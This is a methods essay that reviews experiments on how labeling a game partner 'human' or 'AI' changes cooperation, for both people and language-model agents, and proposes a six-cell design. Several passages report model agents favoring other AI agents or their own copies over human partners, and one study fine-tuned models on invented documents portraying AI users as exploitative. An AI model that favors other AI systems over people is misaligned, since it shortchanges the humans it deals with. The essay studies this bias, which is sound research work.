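*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) paired each of two labels for a bot with each of three scripts for its behavior. The subjects were also people, who played a public goods game in groups of three with one bot. The screen identified the bot as human or AI. The bot was scripted to contribute all of its 100 tokens in every round, none of them, or the group's average from the round before. Over ten rounds, the 236 people in the final sample contributed 0.4 tokens less on average when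 the bot was labeled AI.

A difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the sample was small, so Mutzner and colleagues added an equivalence test. The experimenter picks the smallest difference that would matter, here 5 tokens, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The 90 percent interval ran from −3.75 to 2.95, inside the limits. Anyone claiming that a label makes no difference should run such a test, preferably with limits chosen in advance. Mutzner and colleagues had not preregistered theirs. They also treated the 236 people as independent, although members of a group reacted to the same totals. With a correlation of 0.5 between contributions within a group, which would be high, the interval would reach −5.1 and the test would fail.

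The more serious limitation is that people saw only the group's total. Their contributions did not differ detectably between groups whose bot gave everything and groups whose bot gave nothing. If the bot's 100 tokens a round had no clear effect on what people gave, its label was unlikely to have one. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can see individual contributions. With model agents, a two-player game avoids this problem, and the experimenter can first check that the agents respond differently to a generous script and a stingy one.

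### Adding messages

Messages can change cooperation far more than labels do. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, most of them against GPT-5.2. People cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent when they could chat before each game and 85 percent when they could chat before every round. An experimenter might therefore need to script only one message at the start of each game, which is easier than scripting a conversation.

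A fourth group chatted before every round with another person instead of GPT-5.2. People cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the AI. This comparison varies the partner and keeps the chat, but no group played with a human without chat. Anwar and Georgalos therefore say they can't identify the interaction between partner type and chat.

The 8-point gap also doesn't isolate the effect of the AI label, because GPT-5.2 chose its own moves and wrote its own messages. It opened with cooperation in about nine games out of ten or more and rarely defected first. The gap is 14 points for the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, but that share also depends on the partner's choices. A measure of how an agent treats its partner should count only the agent's own moves.

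Average cooperation can also hide differences in how people would respond to a betrayal. The researchers estimated that 40 percent of the people who played a human used tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and that none did against the AI. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the AI, at 40 percent, compared with 15 percent against a human. These estimates are uncertain because so few partners defected. A script can include a defection so that every agent has to respond to one.

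### A worked design

In the two-player game above, played for ten rounds, the scripted counterpart contributes 8 points in every round except the fifth, when it contributes 2. It is labeled "a human" or "an AI agent", and it sends no message, one message in human style, or one in model style. Combining the two labels with the three message conditions gives six cells. The message makes the same promise in both styles.

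The table uses invented numbers to show the average contributions that different explanations predict. An agent gives 5 points without a message and 6 with one, and anything it favors about the partner adds 1 point.

| What the agent responds to | Human label, no message | AI label, no message | Human label, human style | AI label, human style | Human label, model style | AI label, model style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
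| Moves and promises only | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The AI label | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Model style in messages | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| The AI label, unless the style contradicts it | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The two cells without messages measure the label's effect when no prose supports or contradicts it. The last row shows why the design needs all six cells. An experiment that used only human-style messages would show no label effect in that row, while one that used only model-style messages would show an effect of one full point. The analysis is the same as for other factorial experiments.

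The agents' reaction to the drop in the fifth round is a further measure, because two agents with the same average contribution may react differently. For example, one may forgive an AI partner at once but punish a human partner for several rounds.

### Models told that they face themselves

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested a label on model agents in the same two-player game, with 20 rounds instead of ten. They told the agent that it was playing either "another AI agent" or the model whose name it shared. For example, they told GPT-4o that it would play a game with GPT-4o.

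In Study 1, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Each player had instructions to prioritize collective welfare, to prioritize its own payoff, or neither, which gave nine combinations for each pair of models. Study 2 repeated this with reworded prompts that no longer asked for reasoning before each move or restated the rules and the opponent's name every round. In Study 3, four copies of one model played together, all with the same instruction. Studies 1 and 2 had 100 games per combination and label, and Study 3 had 50, for 8,400 games in total.

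The label "another AI agent" was always true. The label giving the model's own name was false in Studies 1 and 2, where no model played itself, and true in Study 3.

The table shows how many more points a model contributed per round when told it faced itself. Each figure is the average of three differences that Long and Teplica published, one for each instruction the opponent could be given.

| Model | Study 1: collective | Study 1: neutral | Study 1: selfish | Study 2: collective | Study 2: neutral | Study 2: selfish |
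|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In Study 1, every model except Llama tended to contribute less under its own name when it had the collective instruction and more when it had the selfish one. The largest difference was 4.2 points out of 10. In Study 2, the largest difference was 1.3 points, and only 22 of the 36 differences kept their direction, when about 18 would be expected by chance. Long and Teplica write that the changes carried over to Study 2 in a slightly weaker form, which is too generous.

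The increases under the selfish instruction may come from the prompts. The study's main text includes that instruction in both versions, but in the appendix, the Study 1 prompt that names the model lacks the instruction to prioritize its own payoff. If the models received the appendix version, they contributed more under their own name because they hadn't been told to be selfish. The appendix may contain a copying error, but the increases disappeared in Study 2, where both versions include the instruction. Study 2 also dropped the reminders and the reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether the missing instruction caused the increases.

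Llama is probably an exception because its opponent was not scripted. Its contributions changed with Qwen's instruction, not its own. Under its own name, Llama gave 1.6 points less when Qwen had the collective instruction and 2.3 points more when Qwen had the selfish one. Qwen also gave less in the first case and more in the second. In the first round, Llama gave the same under both labels, while the other three models already differed by 2 to 3 points. Llama apparently followed Qwen's moves and hardly responded to the label.

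In Study 3, the results under the collective instruction were mostly the opposite. Sonnet contributed up to 2.5 points more under its own name, Llama contributed up to 1.5 more, and Qwen contributed more for the first five rounds. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any instruction. With the selfish instruction, Qwen contributed up to 2.5 points more, Llama contributed less, and Sonnet's contributions didn't change.

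Study 3 also changed the game, so its results and Study 2's don't establish that a true label encourages cooperation and a false one discourages it. Four players shared the pool in Study 3, so a player lost 0.6 points for each point contributed, instead of 0.2. In both studies, the prompt's wording also changed with the label. Models played "with" a named partner but "against" unnamed AIs, which the prompt called opponents. The friendlier wording could account for part of the increase in Study 3, but it can't explain why GPT-4o and Sonnet mostly contributed less under their own names in Study 2.

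A model may also fail to recognize its own name. In the experiments by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o had no stable answer about what it was unless the prompt told it, and Long and Teplica's prompts named only the opponent. In one piece of reasoning from Study 1, Sonnet took the name "Claude Sonnet 4" as a sign that its opponent was "another AI". Calling the opponent "a copy of you" would be clearer.

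The study has no condition in which the partner is a human, so it can't measure AI favoritism. A model that gives 8 points to itself and 6 to another AI agent might give 4 to a person, or 10. Long and Teplica suggest adding a human label in future work.

### Expectations and liking

A label can change what an agent expects its partner to do, as well as how much the agent cares what the partner receives. These are hard to tell apart from the choice alone. The trust game makes the problem easy to calculate. An agent starts with $10 and sends x dollars, which triple on the way, and the partner returns a fraction r of what arrives. If the agent values each dollar the partner keeps at α dollars of its own, its total is

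> value = 10 − x + 3rx + 3α(1 − r)x

An agent with no concern for its partner (α = 0) should send everything if it expects r to exceed one third, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it expects people to return 30 percent and AI agents 35 percent. It will send $0 to people and $10 to AI agents, even though it favors neither. A second agent that expects 30 percent from both but values only the AI partner's money, at α = 0.05, will make the same choices.

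Labels change what models expect of other players. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should pick 33, and one who expects them to reason the same way should go lower. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all pick 0. In 21 of the models, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Liking can't explain the difference, because players have no way to give each other anything. Kim calls it self-awareness, but a belief that AI models reason more thoroughly than people is enough to produce it.

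People may have similar beliefs. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played this game against ChatGPT and Claude and expected them to be rational and cooperative. These expectations can conflict in a public goods game, where a purely self-interested player contributes nothing in the last round.

An experimenter can measure expectations directly. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, showed GPT-4.1 five past exchanges from a trust game and asked what fraction the receiver would return next time. They used its answer to generate five new exchanges, showed it those, and repeated this 30 times, until the answers no longer depended on the starting data. When they described the sender in different ways, such as "an AI", a doctor or a named public figure, the average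 prediction ranged from 0.298 to 0.447. That range includes one third, the fraction above which the sender profits from sending money.

GPT-4.1's ratings of how warm and competent each kind of sender was together explained 81 percent of this variation, and warmth mattered far more than competence. An "AI" label can therefore change expectations through what it implies about the sender's character, as author labels do for texts.

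If recipients cannot give anything back, the expectation of a return cannot explain favoritism. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 model agents in groups and had each one divide points between two recipients, with more for one meaning less for the other. The recipients made no moves, so their behavior was the same under every label. When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favored their own group. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the agents divided the points about evenly.

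That result is evidence against a general favoritism toward AI, at least in splitting points. But Wang and colleagues found no significant difference and inferred from this that the bias had vanished. An equivalence test like the one Mutzner and colleagues ran would show how large a bias is still compatible with the data.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) probably has the most complete design for model agents. The experimenters further trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described users of AI assistants as either helpful or exploitative. The copies then played the trust game with a partner described as "a person", as a user of an AI assistant, or as an AI agent. The experimenters could keep the partner's record of past exchanges the same under each description. In a separate call, they asked each copy how much it expected the partner to return, and in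 one variant the partner could not return anything.

After ten generous past exchanges, the models trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant with the same record. The models trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 to either. Both sets of models expected the AI user to return about $15 if they sent the full $10, a gain of $5, so expected returns don't explain why one set sent that user less than half as much as the other. But the forecast came from a separate call and may not be the belief behind the choice.

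Kumar and colleagues also replaced the partner's decision with a random device that had the same record. After an exploitative record, the models trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 when a person decided the return and $7.19 when the device did. The amounts in the record were identical, so the difference came from who controlled the return. These figures come from specially trained models, and the clearest contrasts concern people who use AI, not AI partners. They don't show how much an ordinary model favors one kind of partner over the other, but the design could measure that without retraining.

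The worked design needs three additions to separate the agent's expectations of a partner from its liking for that partner. First, in each cell, a separate copy of the agent should see the same game so far and predict the partner's next contribution. Second, a version in which the partner can't contribute shows whether the agent still gives more to partners with one label. Third, the analysis should compare rounds. A difference based on expectations should shrink as the agent sees the same moves under both labels, but a difference based on liking need not, and liking can still affect the last round, when giving can no longer bring anything in return.

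The experimenter should report the partner's payoff alongside the agent's own. An agent that contributes 1 more point per round to an AI partner over ten rounds loses 2 points, while the partner gains 8. A label can also affect whether others include a player. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), the odds of being included in a deal were about 1.5 times as high for players labeled human as for players labeled AI. A game with fixed pairs would miss that effect because the agent can't choose someone else.
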